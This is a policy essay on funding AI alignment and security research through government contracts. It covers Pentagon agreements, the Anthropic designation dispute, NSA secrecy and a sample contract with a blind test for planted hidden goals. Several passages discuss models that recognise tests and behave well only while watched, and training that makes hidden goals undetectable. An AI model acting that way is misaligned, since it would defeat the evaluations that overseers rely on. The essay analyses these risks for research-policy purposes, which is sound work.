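The largest AI contractors are established firms such as Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, along with the nonprofit MITRE. Some of them adapt other companies' technology for government customers. Dawson and colleagues also find that most of the potential value is still in contracts based on costs or on later orders. The older contractors may therefore be better able than the frontier developers to recover part of their own research spending as IR&D. For example, if Booz Allen charges the government for research on testing AI systems, public money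 could support alignment research at a company that does not train frontier models.

GAO found that companies sometimes offered AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. It also found that agencies used agreements outside the normal procurement rules to develop more advanced AI. An official could use such an agreement to order alignment research without waiting for Congress to create a new program.

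### Has any government paid a developer for alignment or security research?

The Pentagon paid for prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", and Cyber Command paid for training. CAISI has announced no payment under its agreements, and the companies bear the cost of the White House accord. No public award record or company statement about these arrangements describes a payment to sponsor a corporate research laboratory.

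The risk forecasts in the prototype agreements come closest to being an exception, but they have no published price. If a tenth of the $8 million committed at signing paid for them, each company received about $200,000, probably less than it spends on one experienced researcher in a year. Even if the entire $8 million had gone to alignment research, it would be tiny compared with what American businesses spend on AI R&D.

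This null result is limited because it rests on a handful of awards and announcements rather than a search of every federal contract for alignment or security work, so a small contract could easily have been missed. OpenAI had earlier projects with the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Los Alamos, but Breaking Defense does not describe what each involved. The government later added tasks to the prototype agreements and redacted their descriptions. Some contracts may be classified, and Britain or another country could have paid a developer under an unpublished agreement.

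A large government program that paid developers for safety research would be harder to miss, because companies like to announce government awards and would have good reason to publicize one for safety. Governments do fund alignment research at other institutions.

The absence is not very surprising. The Pentagon pays companies mainly for things it intends to use, as it did during the Cold War. CAISI is more interested in alignment and security for their own sake, but it could not afford a large contract. It also has less reason to offer one while the developers let it test their models for free.

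## Would contracts free alignment research from commercial margins?

Contracts could keep some alignment research going when a developer's profits fall, and they could pay for work that no single company has much reason to fund. But the researchers would depend on the government instead, and in 2026 one developer lost its Pentagon business within months because of a disagreement over contract terms. Current awards are also far too small to support a large research program.

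### The case for public money

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a method for detecting when a model deceives its users. The method would bring the developer $4 million in extra sales and save everyone else $50 million, including people who use rival models. The project is worth doing, but the developer would lose $6 million on it. A company with a large commercial margin might go ahead anyway, but one in a price war probably would not.

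A government can count the whole $54 million. It can also spend more when companies spend less, as the Department of Defense did for electronics laboratories in the late 1970s. This timing matters for alignment because the competition that shrinks a developer's margin also pushes it to release models sooner, with less time to check them.

Belenzon and Cioaca found that R&D contracts led companies to publish more unpatented research that rivals used. This gives some reason to think AI developers would respond similarly to contracts for alignment research, much of which rivals could also use. A technique for catching deception in one company's model may work on a competitor's, and it does more good if everyone adopts it.

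The argument does not apply to all safety work. Developers already have a commercial reason to stop software agents from deleting customers' files, because customers won't pay for agents that do. A government contract for that work might mostly replace money the company would have spent anyway. Public funding makes more sense for problems that customers cannot see, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, or for problems that will appear only in later models.

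### How far would $200 million go?

Each of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements has a ceiling of $200 million. Spread over the original two years, that is $100 million a year, or 1% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The four ceilings total $400 million a year, about 0.6% of what American businesses spent on AI R&D in 2023. Contracts of this size could not make a frontier developer independent of its customers and investors.

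Contracts could still support a research team. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including overhead and a modest amount of computing, $100 million would pay for 100 researchers for a year. The cost of computing is the least certain part of that guess. Experiments on the largest models need the same chips that the company uses to train new models and serve customers, and researchers can't do much without those chips, even if their salaries are secure.

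The relevant comparison is with a developer's safety budget. Award records do not include this figure, so the example below assumes $150 million a year. It also assumes that the company cuts its own spending by 40 cents for each public dollar, which is fairly pessimistic because it is twice the reduction Lichtenberg found for R&D contracts awarded without competition. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

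| Situation | Company money | Public money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Contract | 110 | 100 | 210 |
| No contract, and falling profits halve the company's budget | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Contract, and falling profits halve the company's budget | 55 | 100 | 155 |
| Contract ends, and the company does not restore its cut | 110 | 0 | 110 |

The $100 million contract adds $60 million of research. The company saves the other $40 million and can spend it on anything, including training more capable models.

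The same public money makes a bigger difference in a bad year. When profits fall, the total is $155 million with a contract and $75 million without one, a difference of $80 million. But if the contract ends after the company has grown used to spending $110 million, the field ends up worse off than before the contract began.

These figures assume the government spends up to the ceiling. At signing it had committed about $2 million to each company, which by the same arithmetic adds $1.2 million of research.

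There is also little reason to expect the money to be steady. The two long declines in federal funding for industrial R&D took years, so a laboratory could anticipate them, but a political dispute can end a contract much faster.

### Which safety research would the Pentagon want?

A military customer has good reasons to pay for reliability. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a critical study from the Brennan Center for Justice, describes autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. The drones made errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. A language model that invents a fact in an intelligence summary could do as much harm. Pentagon policy also requires AI in autonomous weapons to be tested rigorously under realistic conditions. Better testing methods would help civilian users too.

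The interests of the government and the developers are probably closest on security. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials worry about China stealing the companies' work on breaking encryption. Developers also want to prevent theft, for commercial reasons, but a company protecting its trade secrets may not spend enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Public money could pay for the difference.

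The Pentagon has less reason to fund research on when a model should refuse an order, or that might delay a system it wants to use. Toh and Ayoub report that it has insisted on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and has sharply cut its own testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm. It may not be eager to pay developers for more testing.

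The disputed phrase about "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's agreement concerns this subject. It comes from an updated version of the agreement, labeled P00003, that The Intercept obtained. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version with the same label.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase "does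 not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. But agencies do sometimes release the wrong documents, and OpenAI's denial is specific. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the relevant text is blacked out in the signed version. Even by OpenAI's account, the department had asked for models that rarely refuse.

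The request could have an innocent purpose. A commercial model may refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal team, and teaching it to distinguish the team from terrorists would be useful alignment research. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards.

Both readings show a difficulty with the idea of alignment. Refusals often involve a conflict between the developer's intentions and the user's. A military sponsor that pays for research on refusals will want its own intentions to take priority.

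OpenAI says all the models it provides to the Pentagon have safety training and that it keeps full control over its safeguards. It also says safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will help improve the systems. Military money may therefore already pay for some alignment researchers' time. Those researchers could learn a lot from such demanding users, but their job is to improve this deployment.

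### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best recent evidence on dissent comes from a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's earlier contract barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's (2026) letter to the defense secretary. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend its agreements to classified networks and to use the models for all lawful purposes. Toh and Ayoub trace the dispute to reports that the military had used Claude in the US attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro.

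Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The talks collapsed in late February, and President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. OpenAI signed its own agreement on February 27.

OpenAI said it had the same concerns and had dealt with them. Its contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit on weapons therefore depends on the government's own rules, although OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing. After criticism, the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. It also told the government that it opposed labeling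 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked the government to offer every developer the same terms.

The Pentagon took the deal as proof that it had been reasonable. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI obtained real limits, because neither side has released the full contract. In July, Warren asked the department for the text of its eight classified-network agreements, including any terms it had offered other companies but not Anthropic.

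The formal designation followed in March. It restricts the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal grounds, and in April a federal court declined to lift the designation.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations was unlawful. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it and had no sound basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she found that rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government punished protected speech, and barred the administration from enforcing them.

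Four weeks later, on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) names Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao as the majority. They held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

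The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had a real security concern. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the secretary did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

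The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Soldiers need to know that a tool will work, and a private company is an odd choice to decide what a military may do within the law. Even Khlaaf, who distrusts the Pentagon's plans, objects to companies making such decisions. But this argument mainly supports buying from another supplier. The designation went further by also affecting what other contractors could buy from Anthropic.

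The dispute was about permitted uses, not a research result, so the case does not directly show what would happen to a developer that published unwelcome findings. The appeals court's reasoning is still worrying for alignment researchers because the majority accepted built-in restrictions, which are partly a product of their work, as evidence of unreliability. A developer that reports that its model sometimes ignores instructions would give officials similar evidence. To avoid this, it might test less or publish less of what it finds.

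The prototype award itself gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. The company had private customers, so it could afford to lose a contract with about $2 million committed. Telephone revenue had put Bell Labs in a similar position when its executives told the White House of their doubts about Safeguard. A developer that relied on the Pentagon to pay its alignment team would have had to weigh those researchers' jobs against the limits it wanted.

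### Secrecy without a contract

A government can also influence research it has not paid for. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, then asked developers to stop this line of research.

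Accounts differ on how far the companies complied with the government's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

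In their December 5 statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI do not announce a pause. They say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

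According to Geo News, the NSA is considering stricter rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any significant findings. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Foreign researchers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to make these decisions because code-breaking is such a large national security issue.

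No known contract gave the NSA this influence. OpenAI had said in March that its Pentagon agreement did not cover the NSA, and that any services to the agency would need a new agreement. The companies had paid for the tests themselves. So turning down public money would not have kept this research free of government control.

The case for secrecy is stronger in cryptography than in most research, since publishing an attack on common encryption could harm people before they can replace it. Alignment findings are usually different, because people who learn that a model deceives its users can stop relying on it. But some results are closer to cryptography, such as a dependable way to strip the safeguards from any model, and an agency could ask to see those before publication on the same grounds.

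VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. Still, a developer that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the government, even without a contract.

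### Would a civilian sponsor be safer?

Funding from a civilian agency might ease these worries. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, builds no weapons and has no reason to want a more obedient model, but its recent history is not very reassuring.

The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In April 2026 it hired a director, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials said the White House had recently become involved and staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices.

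In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, leaving the center with a larger research budget but less freedom to publish its findings.

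The problem is old, as Truman's veto of the first National Science Foundation bill showed. Scientists propose most of the foundation's projects, so it is still a better model for independent alignment research than the Pentagon or a testing center inside a department. But the president and Congress influence the foundation's budget too.

A second reply is that several agencies could each pay for part of the work, so one could step in if another withdrew, as the Air Force did for MIT's Whirlwind computer. The agencies would also want different things. The Department of Energy might pay for reliable scientific reasoning, and the Pentagon for protection against theft.

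Holding contracts with several agencies protects a laboratory from one agency's budget cuts or one official's dislike of a project, but it offers less protection from a president. Trump's order in February applied to the whole government, so an alignment team at Anthropic with contracts from four federal agencies could have lost all four at once.

Funding from more than one country would be harder to cut off. CAISI's British counterpart has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's budget, and could afford at least a modest contract. A foreign sponsor would raise its own problems, especially if the research needed access to a model the US government considered sensitive.

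### Investors have power too

Like public money, commercial income carries risks. An alignment team that depends on it can lose its budget when sales fall, a rival releases a better model, or managers want its computing time for a product. Once AT&T had to compete, it reorganized Bell Labs around the business's near-term needs without any government agency requiring it to.

Investors have a stake in safety, since a serious accident could destroy a company's value. But they cannot lose more than they invested, while the public could lose far more. Investors will therefore tend to want less alignment research than the public would, even if they fully understand the danger.

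Commercial income also gives a company reasons to withhold research results. A study showing that a model on sale deceives its users could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, and if the developer withheld it, nobody outside the company would know it existed. A government sponsor might welcome such a result, at least if the government used a different company's model.

Researchers may be safer with the government in one respect, because the Constitution limits how it can punish a critic. Anthropic has already won one ruling on that basis. A research team has no First Amendment claim against its own company if managers cut its budget because of an unwelcome finding.

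## How could a contract for alignment or security research be designed?

A sponsor can reduce some of these risks through the contract's terms. For security research, it could set a standard and pay companies whose systems pass a test. Alignment research is harder to buy this way, because a model can pass a test without having the property the sponsor wants. An alignment contract should probably pay mainly for the work itself and let outsiders check and publish the results.

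The table compares six possible designs. The last column concerns crowding out.

| Design | Who chooses the topic | What the sponsor gets | Who may publish | Who checks the work | What keeps up company spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to outside researchers | Researchers, within public themes | Papers and open tools | The researchers | Expert reviewers | Nothing |
| R&D contract with milestones | Sponsor | Results by agreed dates | Depends on the contract | Sponsor or outside testers | Nothing |
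| Cost-shared agreement | Sponsor and company | A joint research program | Both, on negotiated terms | Both, plus auditors | A floor or matching rule |
| Overhead allowance | Company | No set product | Company | Auditors, who check only costs | Company pays part of each project |
| Purchase commitment | Company, to meet a standard | A system that passes | Company | Testers | Prospect of a sale |
| Separately managed laboratory | Government and laboratory | A permanent staff and facilities | Government decides | Government | Nothing |

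### Grants to outside researchers

Governments already pay for alignment research outside the frontier developers. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against attack. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the plan cited how difficult it is to use unpredictable systems in national security. DARPA runs the program that followed, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

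DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program's guide for applicants, justifies public funding on the familiar ground that private industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA tells the companies that taking part will let them help shape how others verify the next generation of AI systems. This gives the companies some influence over how their own systems will be tested, though they also know better than most where the problems are.

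AI Forge funds universities. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge (2026) expected projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists a cap of $1.5 million for the first round, which covers salaries and overhead but not computing or access to models. Each award lasts 12 months. It is formally a subcontract from Riverside Research, a nonprofit, but works much like a grant because the university proposes the project. The teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license so that any developer can use them. The program's site lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results yet.

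Britain's Alignment Project is further along, and developers pay into the public program. The country's AI Security Institute started the project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time it announced its first 60 grants, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic and Microsoft also back the project, and Amazon's cloud business is providing £5 million in computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

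OpenAI's research vice president, Mia Glaese, explained the contribution in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* by saying that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. The selection process gives those teams reasonable protection from the donors. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The winners include economists studying incentives for AI systems and physicists trying to make training more predictable, subjects a product team would be unlikely to choose.

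But part of this budget comes from the commercial margins of the companies whose models the researchers study. A developer could decline to contribute to the next round if it is in financial trouble, or cut off a researcher's access to its model after an embarrassing result. Public computing would help a little. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new center meant to give researchers more of it, but a university with plenty of chips still needs the owner's permission to study a private model. Developers should promise access for the whole length of a project before anyone knows the results.

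### Why security is easier to specify

ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, is buying security work that is fairly easy to check. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* program asks teams to build security-critical software along with proofs that the software has certain properties. A computer checks every step of each proof, so ARIA does not have to trust the team's judgment. A separate "red team" then attacks the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each building team and £2 million to £3 million for the red team. Both companies and universities can apply.

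A proof about software holds only under its stated assumptions, and even a perfect one will not stop an employee from handing over a password. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, therefore also proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using hacking, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. Attackers can still miss a weakness, but a successful attack is hard to dispute because they have obtained the model.

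Alignment tests are harder to interpret. DARPA's guide warns that today's tests do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use, partly because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and exploit it. A model can also learn a goal that matches its developer's intentions during training but departs from them in a new situation. Automated explanations may not help, since they can be fluent without accurately describing what the model did.

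Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a data center has a serious weakness, and a red team would find such a weakness 80% of the time. If the red team finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to about 2%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and that such a model would recognize a test for it and behave well 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls only to about 9%. Repeating the test may provide almost no new evidence, because a model that recognized it once will probably recognize it again.

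The difference between alignment and security results is one of degree. Some alignment failures are obvious, and a security test cannot rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. Both kinds of result also go out of date when the company changes the system. AI Forge added "AI assurance" to its research themes in its second round, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One of the new problems is how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

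Sponsors may drift toward work they can check. ARIA's program first aimed broadly to build AI with verifiable safety guarantees, and has since turned to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI, and cybersecurity is urgent, but it probably also appealed because its results are easy to check.

### Paying for milestones

A milestone contract suits security research. The sponsor can specify a secure computing cluster, break the work into stages and pay for each one. ARIA's teams work in eight-week cycles, which gives the agency frequent chances to notice that a project is going wrong.

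In a contract for alignment research, a milestone should be a completed experiment, whatever the result. If the company gets paid only when its method works, researchers have a reason to choose an easy problem or test. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) faced similar uncertainty about research results during the Second World War, and handled it by buying research services instead of a set result.

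The National Science Foundation (NSF) is trying a looser arrangement with its X-Labs program. NSF says the program will spend $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research organizations, with payments tied to milestones. In *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Adam Russell, who runs the program, describes the idea as betting on teams rather than projects. Each team first gets about nine months to make some technical progress and work out how it should operate. The program covers science in general and funds organizations outside traditional institutions, so it is more a model for an alignment contract than a likely source of money for one.

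Milestones do not stop a company from cutting its own spending on the research. It can assign its existing alignment researchers to the contract, use the savings for something else, and still deliver everything on time.

### Sharing the cost

A cost-shared agreement addresses this by making public money depend on the company's own contribution. The best-known precedent is from the chip industry. According to Lawfare, Congress put nearly $1 billion into a joint research project with companies when the United States was falling behind Japan in semiconductors.

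*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an AI consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would keep full commercial rights to the results. The government could use the results for its own purposes. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance.

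AI Forge has since adopted much of this plan, including the two lead agencies and the mix of universities and companies. Neither the plan nor AI Forge sets a minimum that the developers must spend on their own alignment research. A sponsor worried that its funding would displace that spending would need to add one.

The effect of the minimum depends on its form. In the earlier example, a developer would spend $150 million a year on alignment without a contract, and $75 million in a bad year. The sponsor offers $100 million. The table shows company money, public money and the total, in millions of dollars.

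| Condition on the company | Normal year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 + 100 = 210 | 55 + 100 = 155 |
| Spend at least $150 million | 150 + 100 = 250 | 75 + 0 = 75, if it gives up the contract |
| $2 of public money for every $3 of its own | 150 + 100 = 250 | 75 + 50 = 125 |
| Spend at least a fixed share of its R&D budget | 150 + 100 = 250 | 75 + 100 = 175, if it halves all its R&D |

A fixed dollar floor prevents crowding out in a normal year, but it can end the contract just when the research needs the money. Even the matching rule produces less research in a bad year than a contract with no conditions does. A sponsor that mainly wants to protect research from falling profits might therefore accept some crowding out.

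A floor set as a share of the R&D budget works better in this example. The company can cut alignment research along with everything else, but it can't cut alignment research to protect its product work. The floor also rises as the budget grows, whereas a fixed floor would soon be too low to matter for a developer whose research budget doubles every year or two.

A contract that requires a minimum amount of alignment research needs a definition of it that an auditor can apply. Training a model to follow a customer's instructions might count as alignment research or as ordinary product development, and a company short of the minimum would have a strong reason to call it alignment research.

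### Letting the company choose

The government could instead let developers include some of the cost of their own safety research in the price of other contracts, as traditional contractors do with IR&D. This would give researchers the most freedom, and the company would still have some reason to choose projects carefully because it would pay part of the cost.

If agencies paid an extra 5% on each agreement for alignment and security research, the amount would depend on how much the government spends. It would be five cents on Anthropic's $1 deal with the General Services Administration, and $400,000 on the $8 million that the Pentagon committed to four developers at signing. If the Pentagon spent up to the ceilings on its agreements, the extra 5% would be $20 million a year for all four companies together.

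As with IR&D, the company would also keep the results. If it had no duty to publish, taxpayers could pay for a study that shows a model is unsafe and never hear about it. An allowance might work best as a small addition to another contract, with a rule that the company must publish the results of any research it charges to the government.

### Promising to buy

In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a certain amount of a product if it meets a standard. The company chooses how to meet the standard and risks its own money doing so. Kraprayoon recommends these commitments where the technical milestones are clear, as with secure computing clusters that could train large models.

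A contract for security research could use an existing scale from the RAND Corporation, whose highest level, Security Level 5, is meant to protect AI systems from the most capable states. More than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, are working on a plan for reaching that level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. IFP (2025) proposes making federal help with advanced AI infrastructure conditional on existing standards, such as the stricter cybersecurity rules for defense contractors.

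The promised order has to be large enough to justify the research. IFP expects full-scale data centers at Security Level 5 to cost tens of billions of dollars, more than all federal agencies had committed to AI contracts by June 2026. IFP suggests starting with small pilot facilities that only run finished models. A government could more easily promise to rent space in a pilot than to buy a whole data center.

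The buyer also has to be willing to enforce the alignment standards it sets. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as quoted by CNAS (2026), a defense think tank. A developer that reads this might reasonably expect the department to waive an alignment standard if the best available model failed it.

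A simpler condition would be to require every developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling an advanced model to the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed this, according to Miller (2026), in *Advocacy Group Calls for AI Safety Reviews Before Government Sales*. It would cost the public little, but like any other test for alignment, it would give companies a reason to work on passing the evaluation, which may not require solving the alignment problem.

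Who runs the test also matters. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to let the government examine certain powerful models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for these models and decides which ones meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But they depend on the Department of Defense, so they would be better judges of a civilian agency's purchase than of the Pentagon's.

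### A laboratory that a company runs without profit

The government could also own an alignment or security laboratory and hire a developer to manage it for no fee, as it hired AT&T to manage Sandia. The staff's salaries would not depend on the developer's sales, and the developer would have no laboratory profits to protect.

IFP similarly proposes that the government own secure data centers and that companies help run them under partnerships like those at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the existing testing center and giving it highly secure computing. It recommends that the government prepare the computing facilities early because they take a long time to build.

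Funding a new laboratory is the most expensive design, and a government can still cancel it before the laboratory opens. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop machine learning for its safety program, with strict requirements for governance and security. It was ready to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but later canceled that part of the program.

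A separate laboratory would also need access to the developers' newest models, which the companies might refuse to put in a building that a competitor manages. It might weaken the companies' own alignment teams, because it would hire from the same small group of researchers and because managers could argue that the government now had the problem covered.

### A sample contract

An R&D contract that borrows from several of these designs could look like this:

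| Term | What the two sides agree |
|---|---|
| Task | Find a way to detect whether a language model has a goal that it hides during tests |
| Price | Up to $20 million over two years |
| Deliverables | Software, instructions that another laboratory can follow, records of every experiment, and a report on the company's newest released model |
| Payment for work | $14 million, as the company does the research |
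| Payment for checking | $4 million, after outside reviewers repeat the main experiments, whatever they find |
| Payment for success | $2 million, for passing a blind test |
| Publication | Company and reviewers may each publish after 45 days |
| Outside review | A research center that another agency pays and the company does not choose |
| Company spending | Payments fall if alignment's share of the company's R&D budget falls |

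This would support a team of ten, using the earlier guess of $1 million a year for each researcher. Most of the money does not depend on success, so the team can try a difficult method and report the result even if the method fails.

For the blind test, the reviewers prepare 40 copies of a model and train a hidden goal into 20 of them. The company examines all 40 without knowing which were altered. To earn the $2 million, it must find at least 16 of the 20 altered models and wrongly flag no more than two of the others. A company that guessed by coin toss would have less than one chance in 800,000 of passing. The test avoids part of the specification problem because the reviewers know which copies have a hidden goal, whereas nobody knows whether a commercial model has one.

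The publication clause gives the sponsor 45 days to ask for changes. The sponsor may remove details that would help someone attack a system, but it must explain each request in writing and may not remove the finding that a method failed or that a model has a hidden goal. The reviewers can publish even if the company prefers not to. Bell Labs' 1949 transistor contract gave the government a similar right, but here the government may also have a reason not to publish, especially if it uses the model.

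The reviewers need access to the company's models to do any of this. The contract should guarantee that access for at least a year after the research ends, so the company cannot block replication by withdrawing a model.

### Meeting the letter and missing the purpose

Even in good faith, a company could meet every term of this contract and leave the sponsor no safer. Training a hidden goal into a model may leave traces that a naturally occurring goal would not, and the company's software may learn to recognize those traces. The company could then find 19 of the 20 altered models and earn the full payment, but miss a real hidden goal in its own product. Having several teams create the altered models by different methods would make this less likely, but no team can be sure that its models resemble those with naturally occurring hidden goals.

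The company could also use the software while training its next model. Whenever the software flagged a hidden goal, engineers would adjust the training until it stopped doing so. This might remove the goal or only make it undetectable to the software, and the software would report no problem in either case. The contract could require the company to keep one detection method out of training, though reviewers would find it hard to confirm that engineers had never used its results.

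A company could also avoid the publication clause by changing which project pays for the work. If researchers on the contract suspect that the method fails on the largest models, their manager could move that question to a company-funded project, where the clause does not apply. Bell Labs had trouble separating military from telephone research on the transistor even without a motive to avoid publication. A sponsor could ask for the right to publish all of the company's work on the same question, but many companies would refuse.

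A developer could also meet the required share of R&D spending by relabeling other work. For example, it could call its customer-support testing "alignment" while moving its best alignment researchers to a product. The timing leaves another loophole, because the contract covers the newest released model and the company may have been using a more capable one internally for months.

Officials can catch some of this only if they understand the research nearly as well as the company does. The Bell Report gave similar advice in 1962. CAISI is the obvious place for officials with that expertise, but it would need steadier leadership to keep them.
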